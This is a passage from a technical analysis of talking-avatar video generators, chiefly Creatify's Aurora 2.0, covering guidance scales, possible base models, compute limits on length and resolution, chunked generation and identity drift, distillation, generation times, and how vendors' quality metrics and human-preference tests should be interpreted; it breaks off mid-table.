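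Suppose that for one number in the latent the three predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and that the scales are 1 for text and 2 for audio. The result is 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. With both scales at 1, the result would be 0.9, which is what the model predicts from all its inputs. A scale of 1 leaves an input at its natural strength, and anything higher exaggerates it. Raising the text scale to 4 while keeping the audio scale at 2 gives 2.2, well beyond any of the three predictions. Very high scales tend to look unnatural because they push the video away from anything in the model's training data.

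The scales in the example are the defaults that RunComfy lists for Aurora 1.0. Creatify hasn't confirmed that it uses this kind of formula. If it does, the defaults apply the prompt at its natural strength and double the effect of the voice. That would make sense for a talking avatar, because viewers notice bad lip sync sooner than a slightly wrong backdrop.

The default of 1 for text would also make the two `v(none)` terms cancel, reducing the formula to `v(text) + s_audio · [v(text, audio) − v(text)]`. The system could then skip one of its three predictions at every step and save about a third of the work.

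The permitted range differs between platforms. Runware accepts text scales up to 10, two and a half times the highest value in Ali's guide.

Aurora 2.0 ignores the text scale, and Creatify does not say why. The most likely explanation is distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce a slower model's results with fewer calculations. HeyGen used it to fold all of Avatar V's guidance into a single prediction per step, and MiniMax did the same for the version of H3 that it released. A model distilled this way learns the result of guidance at strengths its makers chose in advance, so there may be no separate predictions left for a user to exaggerate. Distillation also fits the lower price of 2.0 at 720p, because a model that needs one prediction per step instead of two or three is cheaper to run.

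This is an inference. Creatify may still compute the predictions separately and fix the scales on its servers. The price is also weak evidence, since companies cut prices for many reasons. Users can't tell which explanation is right, and in practice both have the same effect.

### Is Aurora 2.0 built on MiniMax's H3?

Few companies train a large video model from scratch, because it is much cheaper to take a model with open weights, which others can download, and train it further for a narrower purpose. HeyGen's TAVR, for example, uses the autoencoder of Wan2.1, an open model from Alibaba. Aurora 2.0 may also have started from someone else's model. H3 is the obvious candidate, because Creatify already uses it for Boreal-H3, one of its general video models. In its changelog, Creatify calls Boreal-H3 its "post-trained H3 model", meaning that it trained H3 further after the model could already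 do its basic job.

H3 is a large system with three parts. The first uses the user's text, images, video and audio to rewrite the request as a detailed description of the scene and sound. The second, H3-Base, generates the video and a stereo soundtrack together, with a shorter side of 768 pixels by default. The third feeds that result back into the model, along with the original inputs, to produce a 2K version. MiniMax says this recovers details, such as small text, that an ordinary sharpening network would have to guess.

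MiniMax has released only one of the three parts, H3-Base, for download. Its transformer has 33 billion parameters, about 13 billion of which are in branches that adjust the network's layers during generation. An operator can compute the output of these branches in advance and load only the remaining parameters, roughly 20 billion. The other two parts run on MiniMax's servers, and MiniMax has promised to release the 2K part later.

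H3-Base comes in two versions. One can start from a single image, much as Aurora does. The other accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, but no more than twelve files in total. Neither is a talking-avatar model in Aurora's sense. In one of MiniMax's examples, an audio clip serves as a reference for how a man's voice should sound, and H3 generates the speech itself. A developer who wanted H3 to perform a given recording exactly would probably have to train it further.

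| | MiniMax H3 | Boreal-H3 | Aurora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest video | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 59.7 seconds, or 14.375 at 2K |
| Resolutions | 768p and 2K | 768p, 1088p and 2K | 480p, 720p, 1080p and 2K |
| Visual input | Up to nine images and three video clips | Start and end images, or reference images and videos | One image |
| Base model named by its maker | Not applicable | H3 | None |

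No source links Aurora 2.0 to H3. Creatify includes H3 in the name of Boreal-H3 and mentions it in the changelog, but names no base model in its entry for Aurora 2.0. Creatify Labs presents Boreal-H3 and Aurora 2.0 as separate new models, one for video and one for avatars. Creatify could easily have said so if Aurora 2.0 were also built on H3. Its silence is only mild evidence that Aurora 2.0 isn't, because companies often prefer to present a flagship model as their own work.

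Several details are consistent with a connection between Aurora 2.0 and MiniMax's H3. Creatify listed Boreal-H3 under September 2026 and Aurora 2.0 under October, so it had H3 and knew how to train it further before Aurora 2.0 appeared. Both models stop at around 15 seconds in 2K. MiniMax's released weights have guidance built in, which would explain why Aurora 2.0 ignores its guidance setting. H3 runs at 24 frames per second, the rate at which Aurora's 2K limit is a whole number of frames.

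None of these details is specific to H3. The limit of about 15 seconds at 2K could reflect the computing needed to make such large videos, and the two limits are not quite equal. Avatar V also has built-in guidance, and 24 frames per second is the standard rate for film. The 2K limit of 345 frames also fits an autoencoder that keeps the first frame separate and merges the rest in fours, since 345 is 1 plus 4 times 86. However, both H3 and Avatar V merge frames in fours, and Avatar V's 161-frame segments follow the same pattern.

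The list of resolutions is slight evidence that Aurora 2.0 is not built on H3. H3's tokens are 32 pixels high, and both 768 and 1,088 are multiples of 32, which is probably why Boreal-H3 offers the unusual 1088p. Aurora 2.0's 720 and 1,080 are not multiples of 32. Creatify could generate a slightly larger picture and trim it, so the mismatch doesn't rule out H3. But fal sells Aurora 1.0 at two of the same resolutions, 480p and 720p, and version 2.0 may well be a retrained and enlarged Aurora 1.0. The one-minute limit doesn't show which model Aurora 2.0 is built on either, because developers can make a long video from short segments.

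The Hugging Face user Shinku, in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, quoted H3's licence, which lists the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States as "Excluded Territories". Creatify is headquartered in California, so it presumably has a separate agreement with MiniMax for Boreal-H3. The terms of any such agreement aren't public, so it's unclear whether it would cover an avatar model.

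## What limits the length and sharpness of the video

Aurora 2.0 can make a video of about a minute at 1080p, but only about 14 seconds at 2K. Limits like these usually come from the amount of computation required, which grows faster than the video's length or pixel count when a model processes the whole video at once. Creatify hasn't published the figures needed to calculate this amount for Aurora 2.0, but typical values from other models indicate its scale and rule out the simplest explanation for the two limits.

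### How many tokens a video needs

Creatify has not confirmed Aurora's frame rate or how it compresses video, so the totals below are illustrations. They assume 24 frames per second and the compression and grouping that Alibaba's open model Wan2.1 uses. Wan2.1's autoencoder merges every four frames into one latent frame and shrinks the width and height by a factor of eight. Its transformer then groups the result into two-by-two blocks, so each token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames.

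A 2K frame of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels is 160 tokens wide and 90 high, or 14,400 tokens in total. The longest 2K clip has 345 frames. If the autoencoder keeps the first frame separate and merges the other 344 in groups of four, the clip becomes 87 latent frames, or about 1.25 million tokens. A 1080p frame has only 8,100 tokens, but 59 seconds of 1080p video comes to about 2.9 million.

| Clip | Tokens per latent frame | Latent frames | Total tokens | Attention work (longest 2K clip = 1) |
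|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 seconds at 480p | 1,590 | 354 | 0.56 million | 0.2 |
| 59 seconds at 720p | 3,600 | 354 | 1.27 million | 1.0 |
| 59 seconds at 1080p | 8,100 | 354 | 2.87 million | 5.2 |
| 14.375 seconds at 2K | 14,400 | 87 | 1.25 million | 1 |
| 59 seconds at 2K (not offered) | 14,400 | 354 | 5.10 million | 16.6 |

The last column assumes full attention, in which the model compares every token with every other. Ten tokens require 100 comparisons and twenty require 400, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Doubling a video's length quadruples the comparisons, and doubling both its width and height multiplies them by 16.

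The longest 2K clip would need about 1.6 trillion comparisons, and the model would have to make them 960 times, once in each of its 40 layers at each of the 24 noise-removal steps. Working through the comparisons in small blocks saves memory, but the model still has to compute them all.

The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. In a transformer that stores each token as 5,120 numbers, as the larger version of Wan2.1 does, comparing tokens with each other takes more computation than everything else combined once there are more than roughly 30,000 tokens, or about a second and a half of 720p video. At 1.25 million tokens, it would take about 40 times as much.

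### Why one budget can't explain both limits

Creatify allows a 59-second clip at 1080p, even though it has 2.3 times as many tokens as the longest 2K clip it allows and needs five times the attention work. A simple cap on the number of tokens therefore doesn't explain the limits. A cap of 1.25 million tokens would stop 1080p videos at about 26 seconds.

This conclusion is more reliable than the totals. A different frame rate or compression rate would change both totals by nearly the same proportion, so their ratio would barely change. If Creatify's 2K frame is 2,048 pixels wide instead of 2,560, the 2K clip is even smaller and the gap widens. So either the model handles the two resolutions differently, or Creatify set at least one of the limits for another reason.

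Aurora 2.0 may generate long videos in chunks of a few seconds each. The computation needed would then rise in proportion to the length, and the one-minute limit would be a decision about quality or price. The figure of 59.7 seconds would fit four 15-second chunks that share two or three frames at each join, but it would equally fit a one-minute limit with a small safety margin. Chunks alone don't explain why the limit for 2K video is so much shorter, unless Creatify makes each 2K clip in a single pass.

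Another possibility is that the main model makes a smaller video and a second network upscales it. In the table, a 59-second clip at 720p has almost exactly as many tokens as the longest 2K clip, so a single limit of about 1.3 million tokens would fit both clips if Creatify made its 1080p videos by enlarging 720p ones. The match could be a coincidence, and it depends on the 2K frame being 2,560 pixels wide.

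Creatify may also use a different model path for 2K, as MiniMax does with H3, and that path could have its own length limit.

These explanations can be combined, and Creatify has not said which of them applies.

Creatify's prices fit a model that works in chunks or upscales its output better than one that generates the whole video in one large pass. The company charges the same per second for short and long videos, and four times as much for 2K as for 720p, which matches the difference in pixel count. With full attention, the computing per second of video would rise with length, and a 2K clip could take up to 16 times as much computing as a 720p clip of the same length. The prices are weak evidence, though, because they need not follow the company's costs.

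Aurora 1.0 was limited to one minute of video at up to 720p, according to Artlist's *Meet Creatify Aurora*. Version 2.0 has practically the same length limit at 1080p, which has more than twice as many pixels. If one minute at 720p had been the most Creatify's computers could handle, the limit at 1080p would probably have been shorter.

### Generating in chunks, and why the face drifts

*AptAvatar* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Alibaba's shopping division that generates 720p video three seconds at a time. For each chunk, the model receives the reference image, the prompt, the matching audio and some frames from the video it has already made. Those frames let a raised hand keep moving from one chunk to the next.

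A 59-second video needs 20 such chunks. Under the assumptions above, each chunk has about 65,000 tokens, and processing all 20 takes about a twentieth of the comparisons that a single pass would. HeyGen's Avatar V also works in segments, each 161 frames long, or just under seven seconds at 24 frames per second.

Generating the video in chunks achieves this saving but makes the video less consistent. In a single pass, the tokens for the last second can draw directly on those for the first. In chunks, the model sees only the reference image and a little recent video, so it carries its own small mistakes forward as if they were part of the person's appearance, and identity drift builds up. If one chunk makes the presenter's skin slightly too smooth, the next starts from the smoother skin and may smooth it further. If each chunk were 1% more saturated than the one before, the twentieth would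 be about 21% more saturated than the first.

Ordinary training makes the problem worse. During training, the model usually continues from frames of real videos, which are clean, but in use it has to continue from frames it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it leaves the model untrained in recovering from its own mistakes.

Giving the model the reference image again for every chunk helps, because the model can compare the current face with the original. Synthesia, a British company that sells avatar videos mainly to businesses, does something similar in Express-Render, the part of its Express-2 system that draws the frames. Express-Render converts reference images into tokens and processes them alongside the video's tokens. Synthesia claims that it can make videos of any length without identity drift. HeyGen also advertises unlimited duration at 1080p for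 Avatar V. These are the companies' own claims about their products, but they suggest that one minute is not a general limit for this kind of model.

A more direct remedy is to train the model on its own output. This takes a lot of computing and memory if the model generates several chunks in a row during training, each continuing the last. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of that work by keeping finished chunks in a memory bank. At each training step, the model generates one new chunk that continues either frames from a real video or the most recently saved chunk, chosen at random. The program saves the new chunk in the bank, and starts again from a real video once the chain reaches a set length.

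The model keeps changing during training, so the chunks in one chain come from different versions of it and contain different kinds of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this variety makes the finished model more robust.

The researchers tested the idea on 20 one-minute videos. One of their measures was subject consistency, a score out of 100 for how closely the person's appearance matches from frame to frame. A model trained with saved chunks scored 98.47, and one trained by generating chunks in a row scored 98.39. Training with saved chunks therefore works about as well and takes less computation. But the comparison didn't include a model trained without either method, so it doesn't show how much drift they remove.

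Other recent models still drift. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report that minute-long videos from two competitors, LongCat-Video-Avatar and Wan-S2V, lose both the subject's identity and picture quality.

There is no published test of drift in Aurora 2.0. The lamp seller can check for it by comparing the face, hair and collar in a frame from the first second of a video with those in a frame from the last second. If they differ too much, splitting the script into two shorter videos should help, because the second would start from the original photo again.

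### Planning the whole video first

Kling's developers use a different remedy. In the *KlingAvatar 2.0 Technical Report*, they describe a system that makes a rough version of the whole video before it makes any part of the sharp one:

1. A low-resolution model generates a "blueprint" video, which settles the layout, the main movements and the order of events.
2. A high-resolution model enlarges selected frames of the blueprint, called keyframes, and adds detail to them.
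3. A low-resolution video model fills the gaps between keyframes. Each short sub-clip has to start on one keyframe and end on the next, with lips and gestures that follow the audio.
4. The system generates transition frames to smooth the joins between sub-clips, again using the audio.
5. A high-resolution video model sharpens each sub-clip.

The fixed first and last frames keep mistakes from spreading between sub-clips. If one sub-clip makes the presenter's jaw too wide, the next doesn't repeat the error, because its first frame comes from the blueprint. The face can still change within a sub-clip, but it has to match the blueprint again a few seconds later. A mistake in the blueprint itself is more serious, since every later stage builds on it.

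This order of work also shortens the wait for the video. AptAvatar can't begin its second chunk until it has finished the first, but Kling's system has the start and end of every sub-clip in advance, so many computers can work on the sub-clips at once. The total amount of computing doesn't fall.

Long videos also need a plan for what happens in them. Kling uses three language models for this, one each for the audio, the picture and the written instructions. The models exchange messages to resolve conflicts, such as an angry voice reading a neutral script, and then divide the story into segments that match the recording. Another component lists what each shot should avoid, such as a sad expression in a happy scene.

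Kling's researchers report that KlingAvatar 2.0 keeps the person and the story consistent for up to five minutes. They tested it on 300 sets of inputs, 100 each with Chinese speech, English speech and singing. Human judges compared each result with a competitor's video and marked it as better, the same or worse. The score is the number of "better" and "same" verdicts divided by the number of "worse" and "same" verdicts. For example, 120 better, 100 the same and 80 worse would give 220 / 180, or 1.22. A score above 1 means the judges preferred KlingAvatar 2.0 more often than the competitor.

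| Competitor | Overall | Lip sync | Visual quality | Motion quality | Expressiveness | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeyGen | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Kling-Avatar | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 2.47 | 3.73 |
| OmniHuman-1.5 | 1.94 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

The judges preferred KlingAvatar 2.0 overall to all three competitors, including OmniHuman-1.5, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Its biggest gains over its predecessor were in expressiveness and in following the prompt, probably due more to the planning than to the sharpening. But the judges preferred the lip sync of both HeyGen and the older Kling model, and slightly preferred the older model's visual quality. Kling's researchers claim in their paper's introduction that KlingAvatar 2.0 has better lip sync than all three competitors, but their own table doesn't support this.

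These scores also don't show that making a rough version first prevents drift. The researchers don't give the length of the test videos or score identity separately. The older model, described in *Kling-Avatar* (2025), already used a blueprint and parallel sub-clips and could reach 1080p at 48 frames per second, so comparing the two models can't show what the blueprint contributes. The method is a sensible way to address drift, but the evidence for it is mostly the developers' account and their sample videos.

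Aurora 2.0 may work in a similar way, generating a rough version of the whole minute and then sharpening it in a separate stage with its own limit of 2K. Creatify has published nothing that confirms or rules this out.

### Making the video in fewer steps

Chunks and upscaling reduce the number of tokens the model handles at once, and distillation reduces the number of times it processes them. Each noise-removal step runs the whole network over every token, so a model that takes two steps does a twelfth of the work of one that takes 24.

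An ordinary diffusion model produces blurred video in so few steps. Distillation therefore uses the slow model, the teacher, to train a faster one, the student. In a common version called distribution matching distillation, the student learns to make the kind of videos the teacher makes, without having to copy any particular one.

During training, the student generates a video and the program adds noise to it. Two networks then estimate how to change the noisy video. The teacher's estimate moves it towards the kind of video that the teacher makes. The other network has learned from the student's recent output, so its estimate moves the video towards what the student makes at present. The program adjusts the student in the direction of the difference:

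`change = d_teacher − d_student`

Here `d_teacher` and `d_student` are the two estimates. The student's early videos are often blurred, while the teacher's rarely are, so the difference between the estimates points away from blur. Once the student's videos resemble the teacher's, the two estimates cancel out and the adjustments stop.

Zhang and colleagues found that this breaks down when the student has only two steps. Its early videos are so poor that the teacher's estimates become unreliable, and the results have blurred motion and distorted hands. They therefore trained a four-step model first, froze it, and used its finished videos to train a third network as an "anchor":

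`change = (d_teacher − d_student) + λ · (d_anchor − d_student)`

`λ` sets the strength of the anchor. The four-step model's videos are a closer target for the student than the slow teacher's videos, so the anchor gives useful directions even when the teacher's directions are poor.

The anchor clearly improved results on 100 test videos of 15 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues measured this with FID, which compares the statistics of generated frames with those of real ones, with lower scores being better. The two-step model scored 24.8 with the anchor and 29.2 without it, while the four-step model scored 27.8. InfiniteTalk, the open model on which AptAvatar is built, also scored 24.8, but it runs its network 120 times for each chunk. That number would fit 40 steps, since separate guidance for text and audio requires three predictions per step.

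The paper's claimed 60-fold speedup comes from cutting the number of runs from 120 to two. The real gain must be smaller, because the system still has to encode the inputs and turn the latent back into pixels. Zhang and colleagues give no times in seconds, but suppose the 120 runs took ten minutes and the other work took 20 seconds. With two runs, the total would fall from 620 seconds to 30, which is about 21 times faster.

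Ten people also judged the 100 short videos, and AptAvatar won 62% of the votes. SoulX-FlashTalk, a four-step model, came second with 20%. But InfiniteTalk wasn't among the competitors, so the vote doesn't show whether viewers would notice a loss from using so few steps. AptAvatar may have had an advantage because its team built the test sets and trained it on about 400 hours of video they had collected themselves.

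Kling's team tried distribution matching but, after weighing cost, stability, flexibility and quality, chose a method in which the student follows the teacher's path from noise to video more closely. *TurboTalk* (2026) presents a two-stage method that reduces the generation of talking avatars to a single step. HeyGen reports that distillation made Avatar V more than ten times faster.

Synthesia is one of the few companies to have published how long a commercial product takes to generate video. Its Express-2 system uses one model to turn the audio into several possible sets of movements, a second to choose the best set, and a third, Express-Render, to draw the person performing it. Synthesia considered the original Express-Render too slow for customers, so it distilled the model to run in two steps. The distilled version took about eight minutes to make one minute of 1080p video at 30 frames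 per second.

Even with only two steps, Express-Render generated fewer than four frames per second, and a minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. At high resolution, a model can stay slow even after distillation removes most of its steps, because it still has many tokens to process.

### How long a user has to wait

Synthesia's eight-minute figure is out of date because it describes Express-2, which FutureCIO's *Synthesia introduces new video and voice engine for AI avatars* covered in September 2025. On 15 July 2026, Synthesia launched Express-3, which is replacing Express-2. Synthesia's *Meet Express-3, our most lifelike avatar yet* says the new model is faster but doesn't say by how much. Synthesia also sells live avatars for other companies' websites, and its *Interactive Avatar API* appears to say they run on Express-3. The model has to generate a live avatar's video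 as fast as it plays, which would be at least eight times the old speed, though probably at a lower resolution.

General video models have become very fast too. In *We Tested The 5 Fastest AI Video Generation Models In 2026*, the hosting company fal reports that its own modified version of MiniMax's H3 generated a short clip in 1.61 seconds. fal sells this model, which isn't a talking-avatar system, and ran the test itself. Waits in ordinary use are longer. *Video Generation*, a guide from the image-processing company imgix, gives typical waits of one to two minutes for clips of four to eight seconds from Google's Veo 3.1, based on 30 days of customers' jobs.

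The closest speed figures for Creatify's technology are for Aurora 1.0. Runware's *Aurora v1* shows three sample jobs with their prices and what appear to be their generation times. One cost $1.12 and took about 67 seconds. The other two cost $1.26 each and took about 91 and 95 seconds. Runware charges 14 cents per second of video at 720p, so the clips were about eight and nine seconds long, and Aurora 1.0 needed roughly eight to eleven seconds to generate each second of video. At that speed, the three-minute median that Eachlabs lists would correspond to a video of about 20 seconds.

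No measured generation time for Aurora 2.0 was found. If it ran at the same speed as those three jobs, the lamp seller would wait about three minutes for the 20-second advertisement at 720p, and eight to ten minutes for a 59-second video. Distillation could make it much faster, while 1080p and 2K could make it slower. A developer who needs a reliable figure can time a few jobs at the length and resolution of the real videos, from the request to Creatify's notification that the video is ready. A five-second trial at 480p would be a poor guide to how long a full minute at 1080p takes.

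## How quality is measured, and how Aurora 2.0 compares

We found no quality score for Aurora 2.0 from Creatify or anyone else. The closest result is a ranking by Creatify's competitor HeyGen, which placed its own model first and "Creatify Aurora" fifth of nine, without giving Aurora's version.

The value of such a ranking depends on what the testers measured. Software can score thousands of videos cheaply and consistently. Human viewers are slower and less consistent, but their opinion is what advertisers care about. Software scores and human ratings often differ for the same videos.

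### Scores that software computes

To measure lip sync, most developers use SyncNet, a neural network by Joon Son Chung and Andrew Zisserman. SyncNet turns a fifth of a second of mouth movement into one list of numbers and a fifth of a second of sound into another. Training made the two lists more similar when the picture and sound matched, and less similar when they didn't.

To score a video, the program measures the average distance between the lists at the original timing. It then shifts the audio one frame at a time, up to 15 frames in each direction, and measures again after each shift. The smallest distance is the first score, and lower is better. The second score, confidence, is the median distance minus the smallest. High confidence means the lips fit the sound much better at one timing than at the others.

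An avatar with smeared teeth or a fixed stare can still get a good SyncNet score. Exaggerated lip movements may score better than natural ones because they are easier to tell apart. Training a model to optimize a similar measure can also raise its score without making its videos look better.

For identity, developers use a face-recognition network such as ArcFace, which turns a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. They compare the embedding of each generated frame with that of the reference image, using cosine similarity:

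`similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)`

`a` and `b` are the two embeddings. The top of the fraction is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Identical faces score 1, and the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / 25, or 0.96.

Real people don't score 1 in their own videos, because they turn their heads and change expression. A stiff avatar that keeps the photo's expression can therefore score higher than a lively one. Averaging can also hide identity drift. HeyGen samples two frames per second and drops the highest and lowest tenth of the scores. In a 59-second video, that would remove the 12 lowest-scoring of 118 frames, or about six seconds of video. A face that drifted only at the end could therefore still score well.

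Fréchet video distance (FVD) measures realism by comparing a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. It extends FID, the measure that AptAvatar's developers used on single frames, to whole clips. A video-recognition network turns every clip into a list of numbers, and the program compares the averages and the spread of the two sets:

`FVD = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^½)`

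`m` is the average list for each set, `C` is a table of how the entries in those lists vary together, and `Tr` adds up the diagonal of a table. With one number per clip, the formula becomes the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose real clips average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and generated clips average 11 with a standard deviation of 1. The FVD is 1² + 2² = 5, and most of that comes from the generated clips varying too little.

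A low FVD means that a model's videos, as a group, resemble real footage. The lamp seller can't use it to check whether one advertisement looks right. The score also depends on how many clips are used and which real footage they are compared with, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. It tends to be more sensitive to how the frames look than to how people move.

### What viewers can be asked

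In a mean opinion score, viewers rate each video from 1 to 5 and the tester averages the ratings. The method is simple, but one viewer's 4 may be another's 3, and ratings also depend on which other videos viewers see in the same session. Once most videos score close to 5, the scale can no longer separate them.

Pairwise tests avoid some of this by showing two videos and asking which is better. When there are many models, a rating system turns the votes into one score for each. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a guide to a website-building benchmark, describes a leaderboard that uses a common method called Bradley-Terry. Testers often report the result on the Elo scale from chess, where the predicted win rate is:

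`P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))`

`d` is A's rating minus B's. If A leads by 100 points, `10^(−0.25)` is about 0.56 and 1 / 1.56 is about 0.64, so viewers should prefer A about 64% of the time. If A leads by 200 points, that rises to about 76%.

The original Elo method updates the ratings after every vote, so the order of the votes affects the final ratings. With a typical step size of 32, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a defeat. Bradley-Terry avoids this order effect by fitting all the votes together. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that rankings can depend on how the operator implements the system.

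Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. If model A wins 64 of 100 votes, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 73%, a lead of roughly 30 to 180 rating points. Ratings are also relative, so the top-rated model may still be poor if the others are worse.

In the most demanding tests, viewers judge whether a clip is real. If they see a real clip beside a generated one, guessing is right 50% of the time. If they see one clip alone, the tester also needs to know how often they accept real footage, because people who expect fakes start to doubt real clips too.

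Tavus makes avatars for live video calls. According to gen-ai.news' *Nearly half of test subjects mistook Tavus' AI video avatar for a real person* (2026), 48% of participants in a Tavus study believed they had spoken to a person after one minute with its Griffin model. Earlier systems had reached about 2%. That is a big improvement, but judging how close Griffin is to a human caller would also require knowing how often participants believed they had spoken to a person when they really had.

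### HeyGen's evaluation of Avatar V

HeyGen's 2026 technical report on Avatar V uses nearly all of these methods on one set of videos, so it shows how closely their results agree. HeyGen collected 70 test cases from online videos, each with two clips of the same person in different scenes. One clip shows the model what the person looks like, and the other supplies a first frame and the audio to perform. A model can't do well on this cross-scene test just by copying the first clip.

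HeyGen compared Avatar V with Kling O3 Pro, Google's Veo 3.1, OmniHuman 1.5 and Seedance 2.0. It computed the software scores on the 36 cases where all five models produced a valid video. For the opinion scores, at least two trained annotators rated each video without knowing which model had made it. The table pairs each software score with the human rating that covers roughly the same quality. Q-Align is a model that estimates how people would rate the picture quality of a frame.

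| | SyncNet confidence | People: lip sync | Face similarity | People: identity | Q-Align | People: visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 7.93 | – | 0.861 | – | 4.75 | – |
| Avatar V | 8.97 | 4.69 | 0.840 | 4.98 | 4.85 | 4.78 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 8.86 | 4.64 | 0.823 | 4.84 | 4.85 | 4.17 |
| Veo 3.1 | 8.05 | 4.62 | 0.714 | 4.34 | 4.95 | 4.76 |
| OmniHuman 1.5 | 7.53 | 4.04 | 0.732 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 3.81 |
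| Kling O3 Pro | 5.16 | 4.40 | 0.838 | 4.18 | 4.80 | 4.45 |

Avatar V came first on every human rating and nearly every software score, but the software scores were poor predictors of the human ratings overall. Kling O3 Pro's face similarity was almost level with Avatar V's, yet people gave it the lowest identity rating. It also had by far the worst SyncNet confidence, but people preferred its lip sync to OmniHuman's. The soundtrack may explain part of that mismatch, since HeyGen notes that some competitors generated audio that didn't match the original speech.

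Three of the models also score higher than real recordings on SyncNet confidence, though their lip sync can't be better than real. Avatar V's smallest distance is 6.75, almost the same as the 6.76 for real footage. Its confidence is therefore higher because its audio and video match less well at the wrong timings, probably because its mouth movements are more distinct than those of ordinary speakers. Four models also score higher than real recordings on Q-Align. HeyGen found Veo 3.1's output noticeably over-sharpened and thinks this can inflate the score.

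Three annotators voted on each pair in the pairwise test. The majority preferred Avatar V to Kling O3 Pro in 69.6% of 69 cases, to Seedance 2.0 in 68.9% of 45, to Veo 3.1 in 72.5% of 40, and to OmniHuman 1.5 in 85.7% of 70. The number of cases varies because some commercial services refused pictures of celebrities. A win rate of 69.6% corresponds to a lead of about 144 Elo points.

HeyGen's last test, which it calls the Avatar Turing Test, showed three annotators 18 pairs, each with a real clip and its Avatar V counterpart. They picked the real clip in 42 of 54 judgments, or 77.8%. HeyGen also reports that Avatar V fooled at least one annotator in 11 of the 18 pairs. Since there were only 12 wrong answers, ten of those pairs fooled one annotator and one fooled two, so the majority was right in 17 of 18 cases.

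HeyGen ran all of these tests itself, with annotators who follow its own rating system. If that system also shaped the human feedback used in training, Avatar V was trained to meet the standard the annotators later applied. The software scores have a similar weakness, because training penalized poor lip sync and lost likeness, and SyncNet and ArcFace measure much the same qualities.

HeyGen has made its other cross-scene benchmark easier to check. HeyGen's *Generate Your Talking Avatar from Video Reference*, the model card for TAVR, comes with a list of 158 pairs of clips from the public TalkVid dataset, with each clip's start and end times. TAVR preserved the person's identity better than any other method in the test. It scored 16.42 for overall quality, while the runner-up scored 14.13. The overall score has no natural unit, so a 16% higher score doesn't mean the videos look 16% better.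 HeyGen has also released the model's weights and code, so outsiders can repeat the test. They could run Aurora 2.0 on the same target pictures and audio, although it has no input for the reference clips.

### What "84.4% indistinguishable" means

HeyGen advertises its current model, Avatar 6, as "84.4% indistinguishable from real footage", up from 44.4% for Avatar V. The test did not show that Avatar 6 fools people 84.4% of the time, though many readers will interpret the figure that way.

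Viewers saw a real clip and an Avatar 6 clip with the same sentence and audio, and chose the one they thought was real. In 270 answers, they chose the real clip 57.8% of the time and Avatar 6 42.2% of the time. HeyGen then doubled the 42.2% to get 84.4%. The doubling makes sense if every viewer either recognises the real clip with certainty or guesses at random. Half of the random guesses would be wrong, so 42.2% wrong answers would imply that 84.4% of viewers were guessing. Viewers seldom divide so neatly into these two groups, and many will have had a weak hunch.

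With 270 answers, the plausible range for the headline figure is about 73% to 96%. Avatar V's 44.4% is exactly double the 22.2% error rate in the earlier test, so it almost certainly comes from those 54 judgments by three trained annotators. The plausible range for that figure is about 22% to 67%. The two ranges don't overlap, so Avatar 6 is probably a real improvement. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the newer test included outside raters, who may be easier to fool than trained annotators.

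The single-clip results are more informative for advertising, because people watching an ad don't see a real version alongside it. Viewers judged 78.9% of real recordings to be real, compared with 65.1% of Avatar 6 clips that used the person's own voice and 56.5% of those that used a HeyGen synthetic voice. The synthetic voice therefore accounts for more than a third of the gap between real recordings and fully synthetic clips. A synthetic voice would probably make Aurora 2.0 clips less convincing too, since the model uses the audio it is given, so the lamp seller has a reason to record the voice-over in person.

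### Creatify's own evidence

Creatify called Aurora 1.0 "state-of-the-art" when it launched. The slogan for version 2.0 on ElevenLabs is "Full expressiveness, not just lip sync", and Creatify Labs calls the model one of its "frontier models" and describes its videos as lifelike. None of these pages includes a score to support these claims.

Creatify Labs says it treats realism as measurable, tests models on identical inputs, and tracks the specific faults that reveal a video is generated. It also says it reports the results and "would rather publish a weakness than hide it". That is a good policy, and a report on Aurora 2.0 that followed it would answer most of the questions here, but no such report has turned up, nor has a list of the model's known weaknesses.

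Creatify has published *VideoAdAgent Bench v1*, an open evaluation of software agents that make complete video ads. Creatify's agent wins 95% of comparisons with general video models and 85% of those with competing agents. Creatify graded the ads with the rubric its team uses for its own production work. The 95% figure is also less surprising than it looks, because the agent delivers an edited ad while the general models deliver raw clips.

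These results don't measure Aurora 2.0's quality. According to the technical report *Creatify Agent*, the system plans the ad, picks a video generator for each shot, adds sound and text, and checks the result against the brief. Even if Aurora made some of the shots, a viewer's preference for the finished ad couldn't show how good the avatar was.

The closest thing to a quality comparison for Aurora itself is Creatify's article *Aurora vs HeyGen avatar*, which compares it with HeyGen's Avatar IV. The article emphasizes what the two share, including diffusion, audio control and the need to invent gestures that the photo doesn't show. HeyGen has since moved on to Avatar V and Avatar 6, so its side of the comparison is out of date, whichever version of Aurora the article describes.

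### Where competitors rank Creatify

HeyGen's ranking of avatars made "from a single photo and speech" is the most relevant comparison available, because Aurora 2.0 uses the same inputs. HeyGen gives each product an overall score and reports how often viewers preferred Avatar 6 to it.

| Product | Overall score | Avatar 6 preferred |
|---|---|---|
| HeyGen Avatar 6 | 4.00 | – |
| VEED Fabric 1.0 | 3.68 | 69.6% |
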